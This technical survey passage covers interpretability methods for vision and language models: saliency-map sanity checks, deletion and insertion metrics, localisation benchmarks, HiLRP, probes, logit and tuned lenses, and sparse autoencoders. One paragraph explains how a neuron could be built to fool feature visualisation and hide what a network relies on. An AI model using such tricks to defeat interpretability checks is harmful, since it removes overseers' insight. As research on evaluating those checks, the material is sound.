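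Critics have also questioned the measures and the tasks. Binder and colleagues cite a reply to the original paper which showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs of the attributions are kept. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some methods fail because of the choice of task, not because they ignore the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the numerical measures sometimes distinguished the trained network from the random one even when their maps looked alike. The choice of measure also matters for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the classification layer of HiT, a vision transformer, lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary correlation between scores.

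The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a first check, not a final judgment of existing methods. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but think the similarity score should be used only to test whether it responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection to the z⁺-rule, because Sixt and colleagues found that its maps converge even when no weights are randomized.

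### Comparing the maps for two classes

The analyst can also compare the map for the predicted class with the map for another class, without changing the network. This takes only two backward passes. If the maps are identical, they cannot explain why the network predicted one class over the other. Attention rollout fails this test because it produces the same map for every class.

Similar maps for two classes are sometimes correct, however. A network choosing between two breeds of spaniel has to use the same part of the image, the dog, for both. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with misclassified ImageNet photographs, where the right and wrong classes almost always drew on the same object. The test is more informative when the evidence for the two classes should be in different places, as with a cat and a dog in one photograph.

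The same comparison works for captions. HiLRP is a version of LRP for newer vision transformers, and its developers applied it to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For a picture of a koala, "a photo of a koala" scored 0.33 and "a photo of a car" scored 0.20. More of the positive relevance fell on the animal with the koala caption than with the car caption. The developers present this only as an illustration. The population network has a single output, so the Disney World analyst has no second class to compare and must use other tests.

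### Deleting the high-scoring pixels

A map may respond to the weights and the class and still pick out the wrong pixels. In a deletion test, a program replaces pixels with a neutral value such as black, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step. In an insertion test, it starts with a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) scores both tests by the average probability over all steps. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

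The deletion and insertion tests can give opposite results. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison of methods on VGG-16, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, and the worst insertion score, 0.098. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. The results for Integrated Gradients probably differ because it gives high scores to scattered pixels. Removing these pixels damages the texture of the whole image, but restoring them gives the network little that it can recognise.

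As with painting over the car parks, the output may also fall only because the edited image looks unlike the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that this effect alone can explain an apparently good score. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to delete the high-scoring pixels from all the training images and train a new classifier on what is left. The edited images then resemble the training data, and accuracy should drop sharply if the deleted pixels carried important information. But the new classifier may use clues that the original ignored, so this partly tests the data rather than the original model. It also requires training a new classifier for every method and every amount of deletion.

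### A high score through the wrong channels

Zhang and McMillan found a more troubling weakness in the insertion test. They wrote a program that adjusts a map to maximise its insertion score. The resulting maps were fragmented patches that made little sense to the eye, yet on ImageNet they scored 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50. Established methods scored at most 0.487 and 0.566 respectively.

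To see how these maps worked, they looked inside the network. For each image, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced the predicted class most, until its probability had halved. These were the channels that supported the original prediction. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off, and calculated the share of the score that survived:

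ρ = insertion score without the supporting channels / normal insertion score

For established methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46. For the optimised maps it was 0.79 on VGG-16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. The optimised maps therefore produced the right class mostly through channels the original prediction had not depended on, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

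When run on an all-black image, the optimisation induced the requested class in 95% of attempts on VGG-16 and 97% on ResNet-50. The image contained nothing to recognise, so the pattern of the mask must have triggered the network.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push an activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, ρ fell to 0.36 and 0.42, and the black image produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. The insertion scores, 0.512 and 0.590, were still slightly higher than those of the established methods. A looser version had an acceptable ρ on VGG-16 but failed the black-image test 95% of the time, so both checks are worth running.

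The results are less clear for transformers. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the team hid image patches instead of switching off channels. The optimised maps had a ratio of 0.453, slightly lower than AttnLRP's 0.467. The black-image test still separated the optimised maps from the ClipGrad maps, at 99.5% against 0.1%. There is no agreed value of ρ at which a map becomes unfaithful, and switching off channels can create internal states that never occur naturally. Still, these experiments show that a good insertion score does not establish that a map reflects how the model reached its prediction.

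### Checking the location

Localisation tests compare the map with the position of an object that people have marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls within a box around the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The objects were so large and central that a random point hit the box about 60% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of 11 methods scored at least 0.92, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

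A stricter version measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside the object's outline. A uniform map would get 0.18. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, but 0.51 on the stricter measure. No method exceeded 0.60 on it for any network. The HiLRP experiments also included a control, a fixed blob in the centre of the picture made without using the image. It beat every attribution method on two other common localisation measures.

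Localisation also rests on the assumption that the model uses the object itself. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that highlights the boat scores well even though it is wrong. The test is most useful when researchers have planted a clue in the training data and confirmed that the network relies on it. Nobody knows where the evidence should be in the Disney World image, which is why the analyst wants a map.

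### Results across eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformer variants. The results for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order derivatives, depended heavily on the network. Instability measures how much a map changes when slight noise is added to the image, so lower is better.

| Network | How it mixes positions | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM++, pointing game | Grad-CAM, instability | Grad-CAM++, instability |
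|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention across the whole image | 0.93 | 0.49 | 1.94 | 17.18 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MaxViT-S | Alternating local and global attention | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention, a cheaper formula without softmax | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

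Rankings of attribution methods transferred only weakly from one network to another. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. These rankings use the pointing game, and the order changes under the stricter localisation measure, but Grad-CAM does badly on EfficientViT by both measures. Someone who chose a method for a transformer based on its ResNet-50 results could therefore easily choose badly.

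Attention rollout could be used only on ViT-B/16, because it needs a single attention matrix over the whole image and a special token that collects the result, and no other network has both. Of the seven transformers, the published rules for AttnLRP also covered only ViT-B/16. Rollout was the most stable method on that network, with an instability of 0.09. But it hit the object only 64% of the time, barely better than a random point, so its maps were stable largely because they were nearly flat.

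The benchmark's main faithfulness score was uninformative. For each image, a program altered small random sets of pixels and correlated the change in the output with the total attribution of those pixels. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks, and a significance test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues say that this applies only to the settings they used. Each set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so it isn't surprising that the output barely changed. A different faithfulness score varied more but was inconsistent. For Grad-CAM, it was 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

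The instability of 17.18 also needs caution because it is an average from one run with one random seed, and a few extreme images dominate it. In a second run on 100 images, the average for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 18.1, but the median was 2.0. The worst image reached 523, and 12 images had no usable map. On a typical image, the method was therefore about ten times as unstable as on ResNet-50, not 90 times. Plain Grad-CAM scored 0.27 in the second run instead of 1.94, apparently because that run used different software and settings.

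The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every score before testing, so it treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. This is questionable because the signs mattered so much in the dispute over randomisation.

### HiLRP and the missing rules

Nishankar and colleagues proposed HiLRP in September 2026 as a remedy for the lack of rules. They observed that the newer transformers arrange their operations differently but use only four types:

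- Linear maps, such as weighted sums and the merging of neighbouring patches.
- Products of two quantities that both depend on the image, such as attention weights and values.
- Normalisation and gating, which divide or scale activations by a quantity calculated from them.
- Reindexing, which moves numbers around without combining them.

Each type of operation has one rule that preserves total relevance, so a network built from these operations also preserves it. To support a new architecture, a developer only has to label its modules.

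Multiplying each input of a normalisation layer by its gradient can give scores that don't add up to the layer's output. Suppose a layer outputs a/b, with a = 6 and b = 2. The score is 3 for a and −3 for b, so the total is zero although the output is 3. The total is zero whenever scaling all the inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. HiLRP's normalisation rule avoids this by treating b as a fixed number, so a gets the full 3.

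Without the missing rules, AttnLRP produced pixel scores that added up to zero on four of five newer transformers and to about three times the output on the fifth. These broken maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in the pointing game, so a user who checked only localisation would have missed the problem.

HiLRP scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the same five networks. A more relevant test compared the maps with Shapley values, which measure the effect of adding each part of an image, averaged over many orders of adding the parts. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, a smaller version of Swin, the two methods were about equal.

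The method's pixel scores are meant to add up to the model's output, but in practice they add up to between 13% and 77% of it, because the rule that reduces noise in the first layers loses some of the relevance. The method scored only 0.70 in the pointing game on the standard ViT-B/16, lower than both AttnLRP and Grad-CAM. It also needs further rules for MobileViT, which normalises over the whole image. The paper compares 14 earlier methods on 10 architectures, but this is not an independent check of the August benchmark, because most of the scores that appear in both papers are identical.

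The two papers also give different explanations for why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The HiLRP paper attributes the failure to the lack of a final grid of activations. The August paper reports that the grid exists but is unusually flat. This explanation seems more credible because the paper gives measurements from 20 images.

### Depth or layer design

Neither paper varies depth while holding the design fixed. The eight networks in the August benchmark range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size. The two EfficientViT models share a design but differ in size, so the drop in Grad-CAM's pointing score from 0.70 on the smaller to 0.55 on the larger could have several causes.

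Still, the evidence suggests that the most severe failures come from layer design rather than depth. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients from only the last few layers, so errors cannot build up over the whole network. Grad-CAM++ divides by a combination of second and third derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image can bring this divisor close to zero. Consistent with this, the method was stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2, where attention is more limited. The vanishing relevance in AttnLRP comes from normalisation layers without a rule, and a single such layer is enough to cause it.

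Depth probably matters more for methods that trace scores back to the pixels, because of shattered gradients and converging relevance. To measure this, researchers would need to train the same transformer at several depths, such as 12, 24 and 48 blocks, match accuracy as closely as possible, and run every check on each version. The August benchmark would be a good starting point because its images and settings are already fixed.

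### Comparing maps side by side

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. It recommends several checks before treating a difference as a real disagreement. The user should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or patches. The user should next compare the baselines and how each method represents a missing input element, then rerun each method with more samples or steps, in case the difference is only approximation error.

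The survey also proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution:

| Items | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The model and the output explained; what counts as an input element and how the display transforms the scores; the baseline |
| 4–7 | How the method represents missing elements; its path or sampling plan; its mathematical guarantees; approximation error and random seeds |
| 8–10 | The result of a randomisation test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known faults that could apply |

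This would make studies much easier to compare. But a single faithfulness measure is a weak requirement, since a study could meet it with an insertion score that came from rerouting.

An interactive display could help users compare individual images, which a table of averages hides. The August benchmark covers 90 valid pairings of method and network, or 90,000 maps for 1,000 images, but illustrates them with a static gallery for one image. A user who could sort the images by instability would first see the one that reached 523, then others that distort the average. She could open their maps beside a few typical ones and look for something the bad cases share. A slider for the randomisation test would let her watch the map change as each layer's weights are randomised, with separate colours for positive and negative scores to make changes of sign visible.

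Suppose the Disney World analyst has 500 overestimated images. She makes maps with LRP and Integrated Gradients, sorts the images by how far the two disagree, and starts with the largest disagreements. LRP highlights the car parks, but Integrated Gradients leaves them blank. The settings panel shows that Integrated Gradients used a black baseline, which tends to hide dark objects such as asphalt, so she switches to a blurred one. If the methods still disagree, she paints over the car parks and reruns the network to see whether its estimate changes.

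Some methods are too slow to run on every image. At the speeds in the August benchmark, covering the parts of all 500 images one at a time would take an hour and a half, so the display should run that method only on the few images she selects.

These benefits are plausible but inferred from the data, since neither the benchmark nor the HiLRP paper tested an interactive display. Sorting images by disagreement can also miss failures that the methods share. The z⁺-rule and Guided Backpropagation can both produce a crisp outline of the same roofs even though their maps depend little on the later layers, and sorting would put that image at the bottom of the list. The analyst should therefore also open some images at random, including ones on which all the methods agree.

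## Reading what each layer represents

An attribution map links a network's output to its input but doesn't show what the layers in between represent. The analyst may know that the car parks raised the Disney World estimate, but not whether the middle layers represent them as car parks, as dense city or as something without a name. To find out, she has to read a layer's activations, which can be hundreds or thousands of numbers for each position in the image. She can turn them into a two-dimensional map, a synthetic image or the output of a small trained classifier. With a language model, she can also translate them into words.

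### Maps of a layer

A projection turns a layer's activations into a flat map, such as the scatter plot in the analyst's overview. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the two directions in which the activations vary most. t-SNE, another common method, is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours near it, but it shows long distances less accurately.

*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) maps small image patches, shown as dots, instead of whole images. The user can select a group of dots to see the patches, or shade the map by how strongly one filter responds. In a network for handwritten digits, the ten digits were thoroughly mixed in the map of the first convolutional layer, began to separate in the second, and formed clear clusters in the next layer. This mixing is a problem for the class averages in CNNVis, because a filter in an early layer may respond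 to the same curve in several digits, so its averages don't show what it detects.

A flat map of a layer's representations has to distort the distances between them. GPT-2 Small stores 768 numbers for each token, and a 768-dimensional space can hold 769 points that are all equally far apart, while a flat page can hold only three.

*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) draws a word's path through GPT-2 on a t-SNE map, with a dot for each layer. The word "of" took different paths depending on which of two later words the user selected. Singh and Mueller attribute this to the model recalculating earlier words as the text grows. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so later words can't affect an earlier word's activations, and recalculating them should give the same numbers apart from rounding. The paths probably differ because the tool ran t-SNE on different sets of points. Singh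 and Mueller do warn that t-SNE can distort distances and that users should read the paths only qualitatively. It is safer to check any striking cluster or divergence against distances in the original activations.

### Images made to excite a neuron

Another approach is to synthesise an image that activates a neuron strongly, which researchers often call feature visualisation. The program starts with random pixels x and repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases the neuron's activation a(x):

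x ← x + η ∇a(x)

The step size η is small, and most programs add a penalty for unnatural images. An activation atlas combines this method with a projection. It maps one layer's activations for a large set of images, divides the map into cells, averages the activations in each cell and synthesises an image for each average.

The machine learning experts who worked with Pezzotti and colleagues found such images hard to interpret for late layers, where neurons respond to complex patterns. The images can also be wrong about what a neuron does. Consider a neuron that computes

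a(x) = n(x) c(x) + (1 − n(x)) r(x)

where c detects car parks, r detects roofs, and n is 1 for photographs and 0 for anything that looks like noise. On every photograph, this neuron is a car park detector. But the synthesis starts from noise, where n = 0, so it climbs towards a picture of roofs. A developer who wanted to hide what a network relies on could build this in without changing its output on any photograph. It takes only a few extra layers, so the weakness doesn't depend on great depth.

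The same thing could happen by accident if a network processes synthetic images differently from real ones. A display should therefore put the synthetic image beside the patches of real images that activate the neuron most. If the two don't match, the real patches are the better guide to how the neuron behaves on photographs.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. For car parks, the analyst would label a few thousand images, record the activations h_k of layer k for each one, and fit

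p(car park) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h_k + b)))

Training adjusts only w and b, and the network stays fixed. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains information about car parks. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information becomes easy to read.

However, the network may not use that information. In a toy layer with two neurons, one might count houses and the other car parks, while the output is 3 × houses + 0 × car parks. A probe would detect car parks perfectly, although they have no effect on the output. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found that probes of language models can also be accurate even if the information is irrelevant to the model's task.

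Residual connections probably make this worse in deep networks. A layer's output stays in the running sum until a later layer cancels it, so a probe could succeed dozens of layers after the last layer that used the information. To test whether the network still uses it, the analyst can remove the probe's direction w from the activations, replacing h_k with h_k − (h_k·w)w/|w|², and run the rest of the network. If the network's estimate doesn't change, the network probably didn't use what the probe detected, although there might be a second copy elsewhere in the layer.

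### Lenses

A lens needs no labels because it reuses the model's own output step. A language model finishes by normalising its last activations and multiplying them by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A lens applies this step to an earlier layer k:

Q_k = softmax(W_U · norm(A_k h_k + b_k))

The result Q_k is a list of next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped at layer k. The main versions differ in how they choose the translator, A_k and b_k:

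- The logit lens uses no translation at all (A_k is the identity matrix and b_k is zero).
- The tuned lens trains A_k and b_k for each layer so that Q_k comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction.
- The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, sets A_k to the average of ∂h_L/∂h_k over many texts. This measures how a small change at layer k affects the last layer, and requires no training.

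In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) used a lens to study an error by Mistral 7B Instruct, a language model with 32 layers. They asked it to write 13843234 backwards, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. At the position of the third digit, which the model got right, the most likely token changed over successive layers from the fragments "widet", "rd" and "dig" to 3 and finally to 2.

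At the position of the first wrong digit, the lens read a 3 near the top of the model. But when Brunello and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward networks alone, the correct 8 appeared in the fourth-last layer. It was apparently too weak to displace the 3. They then edited the activations h by exchanging one token's direction for another's:

h′ = h + (h·e_3)(e_8 − e_3)

where e_3 and e_8 are the normalised vectors for the two digits. The model now wrote 432348313, which has the first eight digits right and an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the edit works, but it is weak evidence that the layer caused the error. Adding the vector for 8 shortly before the output raises the score of 8 almost directly, whatever went wrong earlier.

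### Why early layers are hard to read

Lenses typically return fragments like "widet" for lower layers. One reason is that early activations are still close to the vectors the model uses for its input tokens, which in Mistral and Llama differ from those it uses for output. InTraVisTo therefore blends the two sets by default, shifting gradually from input to output vectors as the layers get higher. The model may also not have computed its prediction yet, in which case even a perfect lens could not recover one.

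Training a translator helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) compared the lenses' output probabilities with the model's using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. For one set of trained lenses on GPT-2 Small, the divergence averaged 1.019 over the first four layers and was 0.043 at the last.

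Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, it may also derive from early activations an answer that the model reaches only later. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that the developers of the Jacobian lens made this objection. As with probes, the lens's translator can pick up information that the model has not yet used.

The Jacobian lens avoids this fault but has others. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in a standard transformer, the lens's readings make sense only in a continuous band of middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in later layers the readings become close to the model's output and add little. The averaging is also risky because an average need not resemble any of the cases that went into it, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out. If the later layers rotate a vector by 60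 degrees on half of all texts and by −60 degrees on the other half, the average halves the vector's length without rotating it.

The Jacobian lens has the advantage of giving directions that researchers can add, remove or swap to see whether the output changes as expected. The logit and tuned lenses are mostly used only to read what a layer represents.

For the population network, which outputs a number, the nearest equivalent would be a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the network's final estimate from that layer's activations. The analyst could then see at which layer the Disney World estimate becomes too high. She should expect the same two problems, inaccurate predictions from early layers and maps that derive the estimate at an earlier layer than the network does.

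### The cost of a lens for every layer

A full translator for a model with d numbers per token has d² + d parameters. Llama 3.3 70B has d = 8,192 and 80 layers, so one translator per layer comes to about 5.4 billion parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce this in OmniLens, a system they released in August 2026, by restricting the translator to

A_k = I + (α/r) B_k C_k

where I is the identity matrix, α is a fixed scale, B_k has only r columns and C_k only r rows. With r = 64, each translator has about 1.06 million parameters instead of 67 million. This let them train 482 lenses for the 70B model, six in every layer and two more at the ends, with 509 million parameters in total.

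| Model | Lenses | Training cost or extent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 74 | A few GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 194 | About 20 node-hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | 482 | About 360 node-hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B (126 layers) | 126 | Eight training steps only |

Each node has four A100 GPUs, so the 70B lenses took about 1,440 GPU-hours. The run on the 405B model shows that the software works at that size, but its eight steps are far too few to produce a usable lens.

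The small translators lose some accuracy, again mostly in the early layers. On GPT-2 Small, they agreed with full translators on the most likely token 88.8% of the time at the last layer and 56.7% at the first. Training also takes a lot of memory because it compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Scoring only the 256 most likely tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB on GPT-2 but made the translators considerably less accurate in the early layers. Adding a random sample of the other tokens kept most of the accuracy and used 8.2 GB.

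Pettyjohn and colleagues applied lenses to every component, so they could compare where a behaviour is visible with where an edit changes it. In the 8B model, the outputs of the feed-forward networks showed the weakest signs of toxic language, but editing them reduced toxicity the most. The inputs to the same networks showed strong signs, and editing them increased toxicity. Across all six kinds of component, the rank correlation between visibility and effect was −0.43, though six items are too few for that number to mean much. The individual cases still suggest that a layer showing strong signs of a problem may be the wrong one to edit.

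### How the displays choose layers

DeepEyes tracks a network during training and shows a small histogram for every layer. For each image patch, it scales the activations of a layer's filters to add up to 1, giving shares p_i, and calculates their perplexity, 2^(−Σ p_i log₂ p_i). In a layer of 20 filters, the perplexity is 1 if a single filter responds to the patch and 20 if they all respond equally. The histogram counts the patches at each level of perplexity. When the histogram stops changing, the layer has probably learned a stable set of patterns, and the user opens that layer for closer study. In the digit network, the first layer had settled after 300 training steps, while the second was still changing slightly.

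The maps suggested that the digit network had too many filters, so Pezzotti and colleagues cut its first layer from 20 filters to 10 and a later layer from 500 neurons to 100. Accuracy stayed at 98.2%. They also removed a layer from a six-layer network that detects dividing cells in tumour tissue, and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The network's developers had reached the same design after several rounds of trial and error. However, an unchanging histogram doesn't prove that a layer has stopped changing, because the counts would stay the same if two filters exchanged roles.

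ActiVis (2017) focuses on fully connected layers. It combines a matrix of activations with a projection so users can compare how a layer responds to different inputs.

A flow diagram can show every layer at once. In *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows*, Halnaut, Giot and colleagues give each layer a column and group the test images that the layer processes similarly. Coloured bands connect the groups across columns, so a user can see which classes separate early and which stay mixed until the end. The groups are based on layer-wise relevance propagation, so they may inherit its faults. The method also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of images at every layer. For 10,000 handwritten digits, that is about 50 million pairs per layer, and Halnaut and colleagues used a cluster of 51 machines. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, each column of a 100-layer network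 would get about 19 pixels.

InTraVisTo draws a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token, and shows the lens's most likely token in each cell. Users can switch the grid to show only what the attention step or the feed-forward network added. A second view draws the flow of information between components as bands, but the published figure covers only the top five layers because all 32 would be too tall. The width of a band depends on the length of the component's output vector compared with the running sum, so a long vector gets a wide band even if it has no effect on the predicted token.

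Semantic Pathway shows only those of GPT-2's 12 layers where a word's activations shift most. This saves space, but a small shift can matter more than a large one if it decides between two close candidates. Singh and Mueller have not tested the tool on deeper models.

| Display | Tested on | Layers shown at once | How the user reaches a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Convolutional networks with 4 to 8 layers | A histogram for each, details for one | Opens one whose histogram has settled |
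| Flow diagram | Versions of LeNet5 and VGG16 | All | Follows the bands across the columns |
| InTraVisTo | Mistral 7B, 32 layers | All in the grid, 5 in the published flow figure | Scans the grid for odd tokens or pale cells |
| Semantic Pathway | GPT-2, 12 layers | A subset | The program selects the largest shifts |

### Whether every layer needs its own explanation

A grid for an 80-layer model and a 50-token prompt has 4,000 cells, too many to read one by one, so it matters whether neighbouring layers do similar work. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which covers Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of its main results are for the 70B Llama on 10 school mathematics problems.

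The researchers first compared the size of each layer's output with the running sum it is added to. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the same midpoint, layers switched from mostly cancelling part of what was already in the sum to mostly reinforcing it.

They then skipped one layer at a time by passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. These outputs changed a great deal when the skipped layer was an early one, but little when it was in the second half. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token. When the researchers skipped a late layer only for earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. The second half of the model therefore seems to adjust the probabilities for the next token, with each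 layer acting mostly independently.

The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final ones at about the same depth. This is weaker support than it seems, because the logit lens reads early layers poorly in any case, a problem the skipping experiments don't have.

The finding that harder inputs don't lead to deeper processing rests on 20 examples at each level of difficulty. The researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens, and the average stayed roughly constant for harder mathematics problems and for questions that needed more steps of reasoning. In another experiment, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work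 over more layers. But the experiment covered only one pair of models and took 80 GPU-days.

The pattern is not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently and collect information, and the model began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. Small models that the team trained from scratch on arithmetic did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. The team also cites work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on a general knowledge test but harmed its mathematics, so a layer that is redundant for one task may still be necessary for another.

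### Grouping layers and scoring them

Fu and colleagues group layers by what each does to its input. They fit the best linear map from one layer's activations to the next layer's and count the independent directions that the map uses substantially. In GPT-2 Small, the count was 740 of 768 in layer 1, fell to 323 in layer 3 and rose to 756 in layer 11. They divide this progression into three phases: feature extraction, compression and specialisation. The count also fell in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and a small DeepSeek model, though only mildly in DeepSeek. It stayed high throughout RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions.

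The phases are not firmly established. Fu and colleagues label individual GPT-2 layers "syntax analysis" or "semantic core", but they took those roles from earlier studies and did not test them. Their conclusion that the middle layers are the most nonlinear is also hard to reconcile with their GPT-2 figures, in which the part that the linear map fails to explain is largest in the last layer. The boundaries between phases also depend on what researchers measure. The depth study divides transformers into two halves, and it cites work by Lad and colleagues that finds four stages.

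Scoring layers separately for each input avoids dividing them into fixed phases. AIRI's *LLM-Microscope* shows, for each token, how much worse the prediction becomes when the model runs without a given layer. It can also show logit-lens readings for the same text, so a user can compare the layers where a prediction appears with the layers it depends on. Leaving out one layer at a time can miss redundancy, though. If two layers supply the same fact, the model can lose either one and still predict well, so both get a low score even if losing both would ruin the prediction.

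*LAYA* (Vessio, 2025) builds the scores into the network instead. A new output step converts all the layers' activations to a common size and adds them together using weights α_k, which it calculates separately for each input. The weights add up to 1 and serve as scores for the layers. Vessio reports that they closely reflect what each layer contributes. However, the new output step changes the model that the user wanted to explain. A high weight on the last layer also doesn't show which earlier layers produced the information in it.

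### A coarser display

These results justify showing some layers in less detail, but which ones depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a Llama model carries forward from a long prompt could see the first 40 of its 80 layers in groups of four and the last 40 as a single row, which reduces 80 rows to 11. That display would not help explain the reversed number, because the model seems to have lost the 8 in layer 29 of 32. Tracing an error in the current token requires detail in the late layers. The same grouping would also be wrong for Qwen 3 32B, because the single row for the second half would hide the point where the model starts to combine its information.

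A display should therefore use layer groups measured on the model it explains, not groups taken from another model. All this evidence comes from language models, so the Disney World analyst would have to find the groups in her network herself. If it has 50 residual blocks, she can skip each in turn on the 500 overestimated images, which takes 25,000 runs. She can then merge neighbouring blocks if skipping each one barely changes the estimate, and skip each merged group whole to check whether its blocks had been compensating for one another. If skipping a group changes the estimate substantially, she should split it again.

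## Finding and naming the features inside a layer

A probe finds only the concept its user has labelled, and a lens describes a layer only in the model's output vocabulary, so neither gives a full list of what the layer represents. Inspecting individual neurons rarely gives such a list either, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the layer's activations into simpler parts, and then have to work out what thousands of those parts mean.

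### Why single neurons are poor units

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron in the population network responds to car parks, tennis courts and sea fog, its activation on the Disney World image doesn't show which of them the network detected.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. The layer can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm as long as few of them occur together.

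Superposition doesn't require depth. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 concepts into eight numbers and then rebuild them. Each concept was absent from about 95% of the inputs. The network dropped the 10 concepts that counted least towards its training loss and kept the other 22, almost three for each number. Some of the 22 formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same axis.

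One approach is to group neurons that respond to the same concept. NeuroCartography, a display for image networks described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), finds these clusters and shows how the concepts relate. Clustering helps when a concept is spread over many neurons, but it helps less with a polysemantic neuron, because that neuron's activation still mixes several concepts whichever cluster it belongs to.

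### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a few active items from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds x from those items:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

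‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that most entries of f are zero for any one input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0) for car parks, (−0.6, 0.8) for roofs and (−0.6, −0.8) for water. The first neuron has the same value for roofs and water, so its value alone cannot distinguish them. Let these directions be the columns of the dictionary's W_dec and the rows of its W_enc, with zero biases.

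An image with roofs at strength 2 gives x = (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder calculates −1.2, 2 and −0.56, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (0, 2, 0). Only the roof feature is active, and the reconstruction is exact.

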